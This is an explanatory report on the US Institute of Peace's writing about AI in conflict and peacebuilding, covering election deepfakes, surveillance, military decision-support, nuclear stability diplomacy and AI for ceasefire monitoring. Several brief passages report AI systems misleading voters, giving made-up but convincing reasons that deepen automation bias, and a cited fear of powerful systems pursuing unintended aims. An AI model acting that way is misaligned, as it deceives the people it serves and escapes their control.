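# The United States Institute of Peace on artificial intelligence in conflict and peacebuilding

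## What is the United States Institute of Peace, and who there wrote about AI?

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) is a public institute in Washington, D.C., that Congress founded in 1984 to help prevent and resolve violent conflict abroad. It has done research, trained people who work in conflict zones and run programmes of its own there. Between 2021 and 2024, a few of its staff and guests also examined whether artificial intelligence (AI) would make conflicts worse and whether people trying to end them could use it. The known output is two articles, one panel, one long interview, one opinion piece and a pair of essays by outside experts. Heather Ashby produced most of the USIP staff's work on AI.

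### A compromise with the peace movement

Ashby described the institute's origins in Waging Nonviolence's *How to make AI work for peace*, a radio interview from January 2024. She said that religious organisations and war veterans had concluded from what they saw in the 1960s and 1970s that the country needed an institute to educate the public about peace. Their allies in the Senate wanted a national peace academy alongside the military ones. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to study the idea, and it made its recommendation in 1981. In 1984 Congress established the institute in a defence spending law, which President Ronald Reagan signed. Michael Nagler, one of the interview's hosts, had taken part in the campaign. He and his fellow campaigners had wanted a Department of Peace to match the Department of Defense, and they accepted USIP as "a kind of compromise".

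Congress funds the United States Institute of Peace ($55 million in the 2023 fiscal year), which by law may not take private gifts for its programmes. The president of the United States appoints twelve of its fifteen board members with the Senate's consent. The secretaries of state and defence and the president of the National Defense University fill the other three seats. No more than eight board members may belong to the same party. The board chooses the institute's head.

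This makes USIP unusual among organisations that publish on war and peace. University scholars mostly choose their own questions and study a conflict from outside, whereas some of USIP's staff of about 300 worked in field offices in Africa, Asia and Latin America with the local groups whose conflicts their colleagues analysed. Advocacy groups live on donations and campaign for a position, but USIP depends on Congress and has two cabinet members on its board.

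USIP is harder to distinguish from a government department. A cabinet secretary carries out the president's policy and can be fired at any time, but under USIP's founding law the president needs the agreement of a majority of the board, or of several congressional committees, to remove a board member. Reagan disputed that limit when he signed the law, and it became a central issue when the Trump administration took over the institute in 2025. In a profile for TheBridge, a network for people who work in technology and policy, Ashby called USIP "a U.S. government entity created to advance peace". An article on its website therefore had some official standing but did not state American policy.

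### Some terms

Peacebuilding is work to prevent violence, end it, or keep it from returning. Local groups, charities, governments and international bodies do it. Much of it happens outside formal peace talks, for instance when someone brings farmers and herders together before a land dispute turns deadly.

A peace process is the series of talks, agreements and follow-up through which the parties to a conflict try to end it, and it can take decades. In the southern Philippines, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed an agreement in 2014 that led to a self-governing region five years later. In June 2025, USIP's country director there, Haroro Ingram, still described the peace as "very fragile".

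Mediation, in which a third party helps opponents negotiate, requires more than calming a crisis. In USIP's *Enhancing Strategic Stability in Southern Asia* (2022), a group of experts credited the United States with helping India and Pakistan step back from several confrontations after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The fighting stopped each time but the dispute over Kashmir remained, and the experts judged that Washington had never succeeded as a peace mediator between the two countries.

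Early warning means estimating where violence is likely to start or grow, soon enough to act. *Can Emerging Technologies Lead a Revival of Conflict Early Warning/Early Action*, from NYU CIC, a research centre at New York University, describes systems that forecast violence, alert communities, inform decision-makers and set off a response, and it rates their success as variable. Such a system can miss a coming conflict or raise a false alarm. Nuclear specialists also use "early warning" to refer to the radars and satellites that detect an incoming missile.

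Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made it famous. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it. In her interview with Waging Nonviolence, Ashby described generative AI in general as based on such models, which is a little too narrow because programs that make pictures or imitate voices often work in other ways. Much of the AI that might interest peacebuilders is not generative. For example, software that searches drone footage for signs of a broken ceasefire sorts existing images.

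### Heather Ashby and Ola Mohajer

Ashby worked on Russia and disinformation before she turned to AI. According to her biography at GNSI, a security institute at the University of South Florida, she earned her doctorate at the University of Southern California in 2014 and spent seven years at the Department of Homeland Security before joining USIP. At USIP she was acting director of the Center for Russia and Europe, and she wrote about the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny and Moscow's diplomacy in Africa. She then became associate director for disruptive technologies and AI.

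She told Waging Nonviolence why her focus had changed. At Homeland Security, she had looked at cybercrime and cybersecurity as threats to national security. At USIP, she began to ask how local partners could use technology to work for peace. Her work there started with false information online. Then generative AI arrived, and she was also noticing how much social media companies relied on AI for content moderation, which means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Both led her to ask what peacebuilders should prepare for.

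Her published biographies describe a career in security policy and international affairs and don't mention building or testing AI systems, so she has more authority on how governments and propagandists behave than on how well a given tool performs.

After USIP, Ashby became a senior non-resident fellow at GNSI and a principal consultant at Corner Alliance, where she supports the firm's work with Homeland Security's science and technology directorate. OpenGlobalRights, a human rights site, describes her as an independent researcher and consultant.

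Ola Mohajer was a senior program officer at USIP who had been a refugee and describes herself as a survivor of war. Her one known piece on AI is an opinion article for the Washington newspaper The Hill, which survives as SMT Center's *Robot diplomacy*. It is the most hopeful item in the collection and ends with a plea for public money. According to the author's note, Mohajer was writing in a personal capacity and was exploring her own venture to build AI for peace. Her views are therefore not USIP's, and she had a stake in the funding she asked for.

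### The work in order of date

USIP was interested in AI before ChatGPT was released. *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Kim, 2021) collected essays by six American and six Chinese security experts, two of whom wrote on AI. After ChatGPT's release, USIP held an online panel, *AI and the Next Generation of Peacebuilders* (USIP, 2023), and then published Ashby's article *A Role for AI in Peacebuilding*, which describes events of November 2023 as recent. In early 2024, it published her second article, *Disinformation Casts a Shadow Over Global Elections* (USIP, 2024).

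| Date | Work | Form | Whose views |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Essays on AI and nuclear stability, edited by Kim | Two chapters of a research report | Qi Haotian and Lora Saalman, both from outside USIP |
| 8 September 2023 | *AI and the Next Generation of Peacebuilders*, USIP | Online panel, 78 minutes | Four guests, with a moderator from USIP's Youth Advisory Council |
| December 2023 | *A Role for AI in Peacebuilding*, USIP | Article | Ashby, as a staff member |
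| January 2024 | *Disinformation Casts a Shadow Over Global Elections*, USIP | Article | Ashby, as a staff member |
| January 2024 | Nonviolence Radio, Waging Nonviolence | Interview | Ashby, speaking unscripted under her USIP title |
| 2023 or 2024 (it cites the Pentagon's 2024 budget) | *Robot diplomacy*, SMT Center | Opinion piece | Mohajer, in a personal capacity |

The list may be incomplete, because USIP published steadily on nuclear weapons, China and South Asia, and AI may come up in work whose title does not mention it. The 2022 study of Southern Asia does not mention AI in its summary of destabilising technologies, which covers hypersonic missiles, missile defence and new kinds of nuclear weapon, or in its recommendation that Washington improve its warning indicators for crises in the region.

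The 2021 essays are the most technical items on the list. They grew out of workshops that USIP's Asia Center held in late 2020. Their subject is strategic stability, which traditionally means that nuclear powers have little incentive to race for more weapons or to use the ones they have in a crisis. Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examined how AI might affect this stability. China protects its nuclear forces partly by moving some missiles by road and hiding others in submarines, so that enough would survive a first attack to strike back. Machine learning applied to satellite data could help an adversary predict where the road-mobile missiles will go. Unmanned vessels could watch the narrow waters that a submarine must cross to reach its patrol area, though Saalman noted that naval experts tend to be sceptical of this.

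A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them sooner. Saalman thought AI could speed China's movement toward "launch on warning" (firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before anything has landed) or toward dropping its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, though she did not think AI alone would cause either change. She also worried that the techniques that generate realistic images could generate fake orders, and that an enemy could corrupt the surveillance data commanders rely on. She thought AI could also have benefits, giving leaders faster and fuller information in a crisis, improving the maintenance of nuclear systems, and helping to check whether states keep to arms control treaties.

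Her recommendations were mostly about who should join the talks between the two countries. She wanted experts in machine learning, serving officers and officials who understand nuclear command systems. Political scientists could attend the sessions on cyber threats to nuclear systems but should not be "central" to them. Qi, of Peking University, proposed firmer commitments in his companion essay. He said the two governments should share their military AI strategies and doctrines, refrain from using AI in nuclear command and control, and agree not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. He also wanted them to keep autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, away from other countries' missile submarines and long-range missiles.

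Saalman, too, wanted humans to keep control of nuclear command, and this agreement between a Chinese scholar and a Western one is the most useful part of the two essays. The essays are weaker as evidence of what AI would do. Saalman wrote that public information on AI in nuclear forces was limited, especially for the United States, so both authors were reasoning from what the technology might make possible. The views are theirs alone, as Kim's volume states at the front.

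The September 2023 panel was a different kind of occasion. It took place online on a Friday morning, by the listing of the Hayden Center (2023) at George Mason University, and USIP built it around its Youth Advisory Council, one of whose members, Oni Papa, moderated. The speakers were:

- Andrew Imbrie, who teaches security and emerging technology at Georgetown University
- Branka Panic, founder and executive director of the organisation AI for Peace
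- Alexandra Håkansson Schmidt, a consultant on governance, peace and security at U.N. Women
- Zied Touzani, founder of the organisation Tun'Act

None of the four spoke for USIP. The institute itself contributed the framing, in an announcement with the breathless tone of much writing about AI in 2023. USIP wrote that AI might become a "beacon of peace" that predicts conflict and eases dialogue, or, without regulation, might prop up autocrats and spread falsehoods. It offered no evidence for either prospect, which is normal for an invitation. Ashby's December article covers the same two prospects and gives specific harms and uses.

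In early 2024 Ashby also wrote two articles on AI for the magazine Inkstick that were her own work, not USIP's. *From Gaza to Ukraine, AI is Transforming War* surveys the military uses of AI in those two wars. iMEdD Lab (2024), a journalism site that republished it, dates it to March 2024. *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* argues that governments should deal with possible catastrophes and everyday harms together. Inkstick's bylines for both articles described her only as a national security and foreign policy professional in Washington. By contrast, when the magazine reprinted her elections article as *2024 Will See More Than 50 Elections Around the World*, it gave her USIP title and named the institute as the original publisher.

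## How did they think AI would worsen conflict?

Ashby mostly expected AI to make existing abuses easier and more widespread, because it would let those responsible do more with fewer people. In her December 2023 article for USIP, she named five dangers: false content before elections, deepfakes aimed at women, surveillance of activists, automated lending that shuts out poor countries, and AI in weapons. She also expected a few countries and companies to keep building the technology and writing its rules, leaving everyone else to limit the damage, as with climate change and nuclear weapons.

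### False content and the 2024 elections

More than 50 countries, home to about 2 billion people, were due to vote in 2024. Ashby warned that governments and other groups would use generative AI to produce false content, which bots and real people would spread on social media and messaging apps. Some of it would be deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made or altered with software to show something that did not happen. In her interview with Waging Nonviolence, she gave the example of a fake picture of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin meeting to settle the war in Ukraine.

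She worried mainly because false posts were cheap to produce. Anyone could connect a free model to other software and turn them out in bulk. The companies' terms of service might forbid this, but she expected people to get around them, as they had on social media.

She also warned that chatbots could mislead voters without anyone intending it, by giving wrong answers about where to vote or what a candidate stands for. She said recent studies had found chatbots making both mistakes, but she didn't name the studies. She thought people who use languages other than English were more at risk, because so much of the internet is in English and software misses local differences, such as those between Egyptian and Libyan Arabic.

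The evidence since then supports her only in part. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied all 78 cases in Wired magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to read the news so that the government could not punish reporters for it. In the cases where the makers did mean to deceive, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that similar content could have been made cheaply without AI.

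Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. Meta was reporting on itself, and both counts leave out content that nobody noticed, including much of what people send each other privately. Neither count measures whether anyone changed their vote, or how often chatbots misled voters who asked for help. Still, Ashby's argument about cost looks weak, because false content was already cheap and making it cheaper changed less than she feared.

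### Women, activists and borrowers

Ashby warned that deepfakes threaten women whether or not there is an election. She told Waging Nonviolence that most victims of deepfakes are women, and that the typical fake puts a woman's head on another woman's body in a pornographic image. She grouped this with "malinformation", the use of true details to do harm. An attacker might publish a woman's address, or falsely report a hostage-taking there so that armed police come to her door. Women who fear such attacks withdraw from public life, and Ashby thought a country could not advance democracy without them. She acknowledged that most of the research came from Europe and the United States, and said that women in poorer countries needed more study.

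Ashby described how the police could identify a peaceful protester by photographing the person at a march and using facial recognition software to search the internet for similar faces until it finds a name. Security services once needed people to comb through camera footage, recordings and posts. AI does much of that work, so a government can watch far more citizens with the same staff. Ashby wrote that China was sharing surveillance technology with countries in Asia and Africa, and Russia with countries in Latin America. She noted that one group in Ukraine was using facial recognition to try to identify Russians who had committed war crimes.

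On lending, she argued that banks and investors would let software decide which people and regions were too risky to support. Rich countries would build that software, and the countries that depend on loans would have no say in how it rated them. This is the least supported of her five arguments. Her example in the interview was a credit card application that a program approves or refuses within a minute, which is very different from a development loan to a government. She named no country that had lost a loan because of an algorithm, and she did not explain how lost credit would lead to violence.

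### Weapons, and what she left out

Ashby discussed weapons in one paragraph, writing that Ukraine and Israel had used AI in weapons systems and that Russia might be using "these autonomous weapons" in Ukraine. She mentioned the danger of AI in nuclear weapons without explaining it; USIP's 2021 essays by Saalman and Qi discuss it more fully. She also wrote that President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, and that Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department was seeking a multilateral agreement on its military use. In the interview, Ashby added that drones with facial recognition would carry out assassinations, and she asked who would be responsible when a weapon acts on its own.

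Her phrase about Russia conflates autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets, with decision-support systems, which analyse information and suggest options or targets to a commander, who makes the decision. Ashby told Waging Nonviolence that AI could give armies more information from satellite images, which is close to decision support, but she did not pursue the idea. Israel has two well-known decision-support systems. The Gospel suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender cross-references intelligence about people.

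*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how such a system might work in an imagined operation. Intelligence analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social media posts about unusual military movements. It returns a ranked list with its sources, a confidence level for each target and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

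An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches the available forces with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in position. The only munition within reach has a larger blast, so the system also gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape.

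People make every decision in this story, but they choose from a list the system drew up and may never see what it left out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this influence on human decisions should have its own rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision-support systems, an omission they blame on the assumption that such systems preserve human judgement.

In the war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

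### Where the errors enter

The fullest account of what can go wrong is *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It surveyed mostly American systems that companies and armed forces were advertising, developing or using.

Their first concern is that AI may work poorly in unfamiliar conditions. A program that has learned to spot flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston may do badly over a Russian or German town, where the landscape looks different. Like Ashby, they note that software that judges public mood in one Arabic dialect is a poor guide to a region where people speak many. Conditions change constantly in war, and the operator cannot always tell that the software has stopped working well.

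Bad data is another source of error. Units with poor communications may report the wrong position, and a single busy sensor can make one area look more important than it is. The enemy also hides what matters most and plants false signs. Some predictions would be unreliable even with accurate data. A computer can work out where a missile will land because missiles follow physical laws that engineers can test. No such laws govern uprisings, and a program has at most a few hundred past cases to learn from. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss, which you can't do however many tosses you have watched.

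People then often fail to notice the error. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine even when one's own senses disagree with it, and researchers have documented it among users of the American Patriot and Aegis weapons systems. Large language models may make this bias worse because they can produce convincing but made-up reasons for a recommendation. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

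Time pressure makes these problems harder to catch. A commander who has two minutes instead of an hour probably can't ask for the original satellite image. Probasco and colleagues also worry that the commander's organisation may see a fast tool as a reason to cut staff and demand more decisions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that analysts who keep deferring to a system may lose the skill to check it.

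CSET's recommendations focus on people and organisations because it assumes technical fixes will not be enough. It says commanders should decide where and when to use a system and withdraw it when conditions change. The US Navy already does something similar with a ship's gun that can fire by itself, allowing automatic firing only under strict conditions. CSET also recommends that operators who help make lethal decisions pass an exam and that their units face regular checks. Each unit should also have an officer who records AI errors, and the armed forces should consider publishing some of those records.

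These precautions are sensible, but the survey doesn't show how badly armies need them. Probasco and colleagues did not know exactly how the systems worked internally, and neither they nor Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an error rate for any system in use. Public records of errors would help most in judging the need.

### The decision to go to war

A two-and-a-half-year project at the Australian National University, funded by the Australian Department of Defence, studied AI's role in deciding whether to fight at all. The project's August 2025 report, by Erskine, in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects recommendations from more than 20 researchers. Their concerns include automation bias, disrupted chains of command, and the difficulty of explaining to voters and other governments a decision based on software nobody can explain.

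Toni Erskine, who led the project, thinks decision-support systems could make war look more permissible than it is. Leaders may feel that the machine shares responsibility for the decision. They may also mistake a statistical guess for a firm answer to a question that has none, such as whether an attack would be lawful self-defence.

Benjamin Zala, another of the researchers, applied the worry to nuclear weapons. Governments focus on keeping AI away from the launch order, but he wants them to take equal care with early warning, where AI could give a leader a false alarm. He would limit how governments use AI-assisted warning data and direct research towards tasks such as checking compliance with arms control treaties. Saalman feared that AI could push China towards launch on warning, which would make a false alarm even more dangerous.

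Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes were less gloomy than some others on the project. They argued that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that their opponent is acting out of fear, which the leaders themselves have perhaps caused. They examined the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Able Archer incident of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack. They also warned that heavy reliance on AI could crowd out the personal contact that trust depends on.

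Most of the project's work is argument and thought experiment. One exception is Paul Lushenko's survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers generally trusted AI, and their trust depended on conditions such as non-lethal use, precision and human oversight. That's mildly reassuring about automation bias, although officers answering a questionnaire are under less pressure than officers in a crisis.

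The report's recommendations include training leaders in how these systems work and stating publicly that humans remain responsible for war. Jenny Davis, a sociologist on the project, would prohibit automated decisions to use force and have senior experts, not just technicians, interpret the software's output.

### Everyday harms and existential risk

Ashby complained to Waging Nonviolence that some people and organisations wanted to concentrate on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), such as AI that helps to build a biological weapon or uses nuclear ones. She said they paid less attention to "everyday harms", and gave surveillance as her main example. She also thought Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 was too narrow because it dealt only with the most advanced models.

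Some mistakes cannot be corrected. Victims of wrongful surveillance can go to court and a later government can change the law, but no such remedy exists after a nuclear war. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, lists dangers on this scale. He fears that terrorists could get new biological weapons and that military AI could start a war by accident. In the longer term, he fears that a powerful system could pursue aims its makers did not intend and do humanity grievous harm.

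In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. If they are right, governments can't deal with today's harms first and leave the larger ones for later.

Neither man was answering Ashby or asking anyone to ignore surveillance. Her complaint holds only if attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern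 about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

That counts against Ashby's complaint as far as the public is concerned, but it doesn't settle whether existential risk crowds out other subjects at a summit, where time and money are limited. Her position was also milder than the complaint suggests. A few months later, she argued in Inkstick that governments should handle both kinds of risk together.

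Decision-support systems make the division hard to maintain. An officer who accepts a bad target because the screen makes it look certain is making a common error. Kimball fears the same error in nuclear command, where leaders under stress may choose from a list of options written by software and never think of a better one.

### Diplomacy since 2023

The one clear result of the talks that Ashby welcomed in 2023 was an agreement between Biden and Xi that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that they agreed to this for the first time when they met in Lima in November 2024. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva earlier that year to discuss AI risks, without significant results, Sullivan recalls. He says the wording of the Lima agreement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed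 similar language elsewhere and China was reluctant to break with it.

The 2024 statement does not go as far as Qi's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, because it covers the decision to fire but not the warning systems that inform that decision. Kimball regards human control as necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it.

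The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026 under President Donald Trump. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

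Bessent described Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI in two ways. He said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI would not act alone in "major military actions", which could leave smaller strikes to machines. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Even the stricter version would permit the strike Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine, because a commander approves it.

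Wider agreements have lost support. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

By November 2026, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, the conference chair said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations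 agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The states did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to hold more talks a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called it watered down. The conference works by consensus, so any one country can block the final text. The talks cover weapons that act without human control, so even if they succeed, the rules won't apply to systems that advise commanders unless governments widen the scope.

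## Which peacebuilding tasks did they think AI could help with?

Ashby wanted peacebuilders to use AI for four tasks: monitoring ceasefires, tracking hate speech during peace talks, finding patterns in past agreements, and countering rumours about peacekeepers. Ceasefire monitors, for example, could find tanks on the wrong side of the line with the kind of software that helps armies find targets in drone footage. For all four tasks, the software would get through more material than a small staff could, and people would decide what to do with the results. She cited no trials of these ideas. Organisations have since used versions of some of them in the field, but published accounts rarely include error rates.

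### Ceasefires and disarmament

In her December 2023 article for USIP, Ashby suggested using unarmed drones to monitor the line between two forces, so that fewer peacekeepers would have to stand near it. Drones on earlier missions had produced an enormous number of images. AI would search drone and satellite images for violence or signs that it was coming, and the monitoring mission would act on the results.

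*AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes* (Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues, 2026), a study for Sweden's peace agency, describes how Hala Systems has used such a system in Yemen and Ukraine. Its software compares satellite images of the same place over time and flags new fortifications, vehicle tracks or damaged buildings. The truce's guarantors or outside monitors then investigate. Other software follows news and social media for signs that support for the truce is weakening. Hala also puts a cryptographic timestamp on each item, which lets anyone check whether it has changed since. The timestamp doesn't prove that the software read the image correctly, and the software could still have mistaken a farmer's tractor tracks for those of a military vehicle.

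Jankin and colleagues call Hala's system field-tested but give no error rates, and they say they chose their cases to illustrate opportunities. They also warn that parties who know AI is being used to monitor them may send misleading signals.

Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), based on roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies, suggests two more uses. In Yemen, local radio is one of the main sources of news about fighting. AI could search the reports for places that come up repeatedly, and monitors could then check satellite images of those places. In Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that several cameras and observers could record the same incident, so that one violation looked like many. Software could match and merge the records. Both ideas respond to problems that real missions had, but the roundtables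 did not test either.

Ashby thought the same approach could help observers watch fighters disarm. This is harder because satellites can show a tank leaving a depot but not a rifle kept indoors. Jankin and colleagues cite related projects that had other aims. One study examined whether machine learning could support decisions about demobilising former fighters in Colombia, and teams in Ukraine have used AI to combine data for clearing landmines.

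### What a false alarm costs

In an invented example, a mission collects 10,000 drone images, of which 100 show a violation. Its software catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are right. The software is still useful for sorting, because staff can look at 585 images instead of 10,000 if they accept missing ten violations. But a mission that published every alert would make more than five false accusations for each true one. A commander who has kept the truce might decide that the monitors favour his enemy, and his enemy might retaliate for attacks that never happened.

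The software's alerts also become less reliable as a truce takes hold and violations become rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 images showed a violation, the same software would produce nine true alerts and about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right.

Narrowing the search makes alerts much more reliable. If radio reports lead the mission to places where one image in ten shows a violation, 10,000 images yield 900 true alerts and 450 false alarms, so two-thirds of the alerts are correct. This is a good reason to combine sources, as Dialogue Action suggests for Yemen.

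Even then, someone has to check each alert before the mission accuses anybody. The mission should also find out whether the errors affect all sides equally. Software that has learned mostly from pictures of one army's vehicles will probably detect that army's vehicles more often, which will make an honest mission look biased. Dialogue Action warns that if outsiders could verify a bias like this, it might destroy trust in both the process and the mediator.

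### Hate speech during peace talks

Ashby's second proposal was for AI to scan social media during negotiations or local dialogues for abuse of women and marginalised groups and for inflammatory posts about the talks. Mediators could show examples to the negotiators, and the parties could write limits on online attacks into their agreement. She told Waging Nonviolence that some of these attacks come from individuals working together, rather than from bots or foreign agents, and that peacebuilders might contact these individuals and try to persuade them to stop.

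Peacebuilders already monitor online posts. Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, has an open-source tool, Phoenix, that uses AI to help classify posts and map the networks that spread them. Local groups can use it themselves. Jankin and colleagues explain what Phoenix is for but not how accurately it classifies posts.

Limits on online attacks would be harder to enforce than a ceasefire. A commander can order his troops to stop firing, but a party's supporters post without orders and often anonymously. Someone who wanted the talks to fail could also use AI to write masses of abuse in the other side's name, and an agreement that treated every post as a violation would soon collapse. These limits have a better chance of working if they cover only what a party controls, such as its official accounts and broadcasters.

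Language is another obstacle. Ashby, who had noted that software handles Arabic dialects badly, wanted peacebuilders and local partners to build datasets in neglected languages while protecting people's privacy. According to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025), the United Nations worked with scholars from Birzeit University and the American University of Beirut to create Lisan, a collection of Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic for training software. Wählisch and Kufus think commercial models built for the region, such as Mistral's Saba, are making such painstaking work less necessary.

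They also cite an experiment by Steinert and Kazenwadel, who asked ChatGPT about deaths in Israeli airstrikes. The GPT-3.5 model gave figures that were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic. That model is long out of date and the gap may have changed, but two delegations that each consult a chatbot in their own language could still get different facts.

A government could use a file of hateful posts to track its critics, because the file also shows who wrote the posts and who replied. Wählisch and Kufus want organisers of online peace dialogues to anonymise and encrypt the data they collect and to tell people how they will use it. The same rules would suit hate-speech monitoring, where the people whose posts are collected have not agreed to take part.

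### Patterns in past agreements

Ashby thought AI could search the texts of past peace agreements, community compacts and dialogues for patterns that researchers would need many hours to find. Negotiators could then use the results.

The mediators whom Dialogue Action consulted wanted something similar, and much of the material already exists. A University of Edinburgh database holds more than 2,000 agreements made since 1990 and sorts their provisions into 225 categories. A mediator who is stuck on a power-sharing clause could ask how others worded theirs. In Cyprus, sixty years of negotiations have left so many records that people struggle to use them. Dialogue Action says that in conflicts this long, myths can grow up about what the parties once agreed. A searchable archive open to both sides could settle some disputes about past agreements.

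A general chatbot would do this badly, because it may draw on business deals or divorce settlements. Some of the most useful material, including mediators' private notes, is also missing from the internet.

Finding a clause in a peace agreement is much easier than finding a pattern that will hold in the next conflict. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025), a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites a 2015 finding that peace agreements are 35% more likely to last fifteen years when women take part in the process. Women's participation may make agreements last, or parties that are already serious about peace may be more willing to include women. A program that compares 2,000 agreements across 225 categories will find many such associations, some of them by chance, and the texts alone won't show which ones are causal.

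Rehearsal is a safer use of the same material, because a bad suggestion does little harm when nobody has to live under it. Mathen and Sharma describe a simulator from CSIS, a Washington think tank, that lets users try out terms for a settlement between Russia and Ukraine. It draws on 375 past ceasefire agreements and on a strategy game that 45 experts played.

### Rumours about peacekeepers

Ashby last suggested that AI could mass-produce text messages to inform residents where most people have basic phones without apps. She was answering a question about rumours from one of the hosts at Waging Nonviolence. She said that missions should train peacekeepers to deal with rumours, start informing residents before the troops arrive, and continue for as long as the troops stay, using whatever channel people already rely on, such as radio or television.

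Ashby gave no example of a mission that had done this. Software can easily write and translate the texts, but residents who think the peacekeepers are lying won't believe a text from them. She recognised the problem and wanted missions to first learn whom people trust, perhaps clergy or a local charity, and work with them. She had an idea for mapping where people in each country get their news but said there was no money for it.

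Automation also makes mistakes more harmful, because a mistranslated message would reach everyone at once under the mission's name. A hostile group could flood the same phones with its own messages just as easily.

Build Up has used automated messages in Sudan to ask people for their views rather than to correct rumours. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?*, reports that Build Up's Mersal tool has held WhatsApp conversations with thousands of Sudanese during the war, guided by a Sudanese steering committee. This shows that a peace organisation can reach many phones in wartime, but it doesn't show that anyone would believe an official denial of a rumour.

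### Early warning

When USIP announced its September 2023 panel, it claimed that AI was "capable of predicting conflict", a stronger claim than Ashby made. Forecasters can estimate how likely violence is or how many people it may kill. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo jointly run ViEWS, one of the best-known forecasting systems.

To build a model of this kind, researchers typically make a table with one row for each country in each month. Each row lists recent deaths from political violence, which groups the government excludes from power, economic conditions and similar facts, along with the number of people killed some months later. The program identifies which conditions tended to come before heavy violence and applies those patterns to current data. ViEWS forecasts up to 36 months ahead and updates its forecasts every month.

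To score a model, researchers hold back the most recent years of data, have the model forecast those years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. For a forecast of the number of deaths, they measure how far it was from the true count. For the probability of an event, such as an outbreak of fighting, they often use the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives war a 10% chance scores 0.01 if peace holds and 0.81 if war breaks out.

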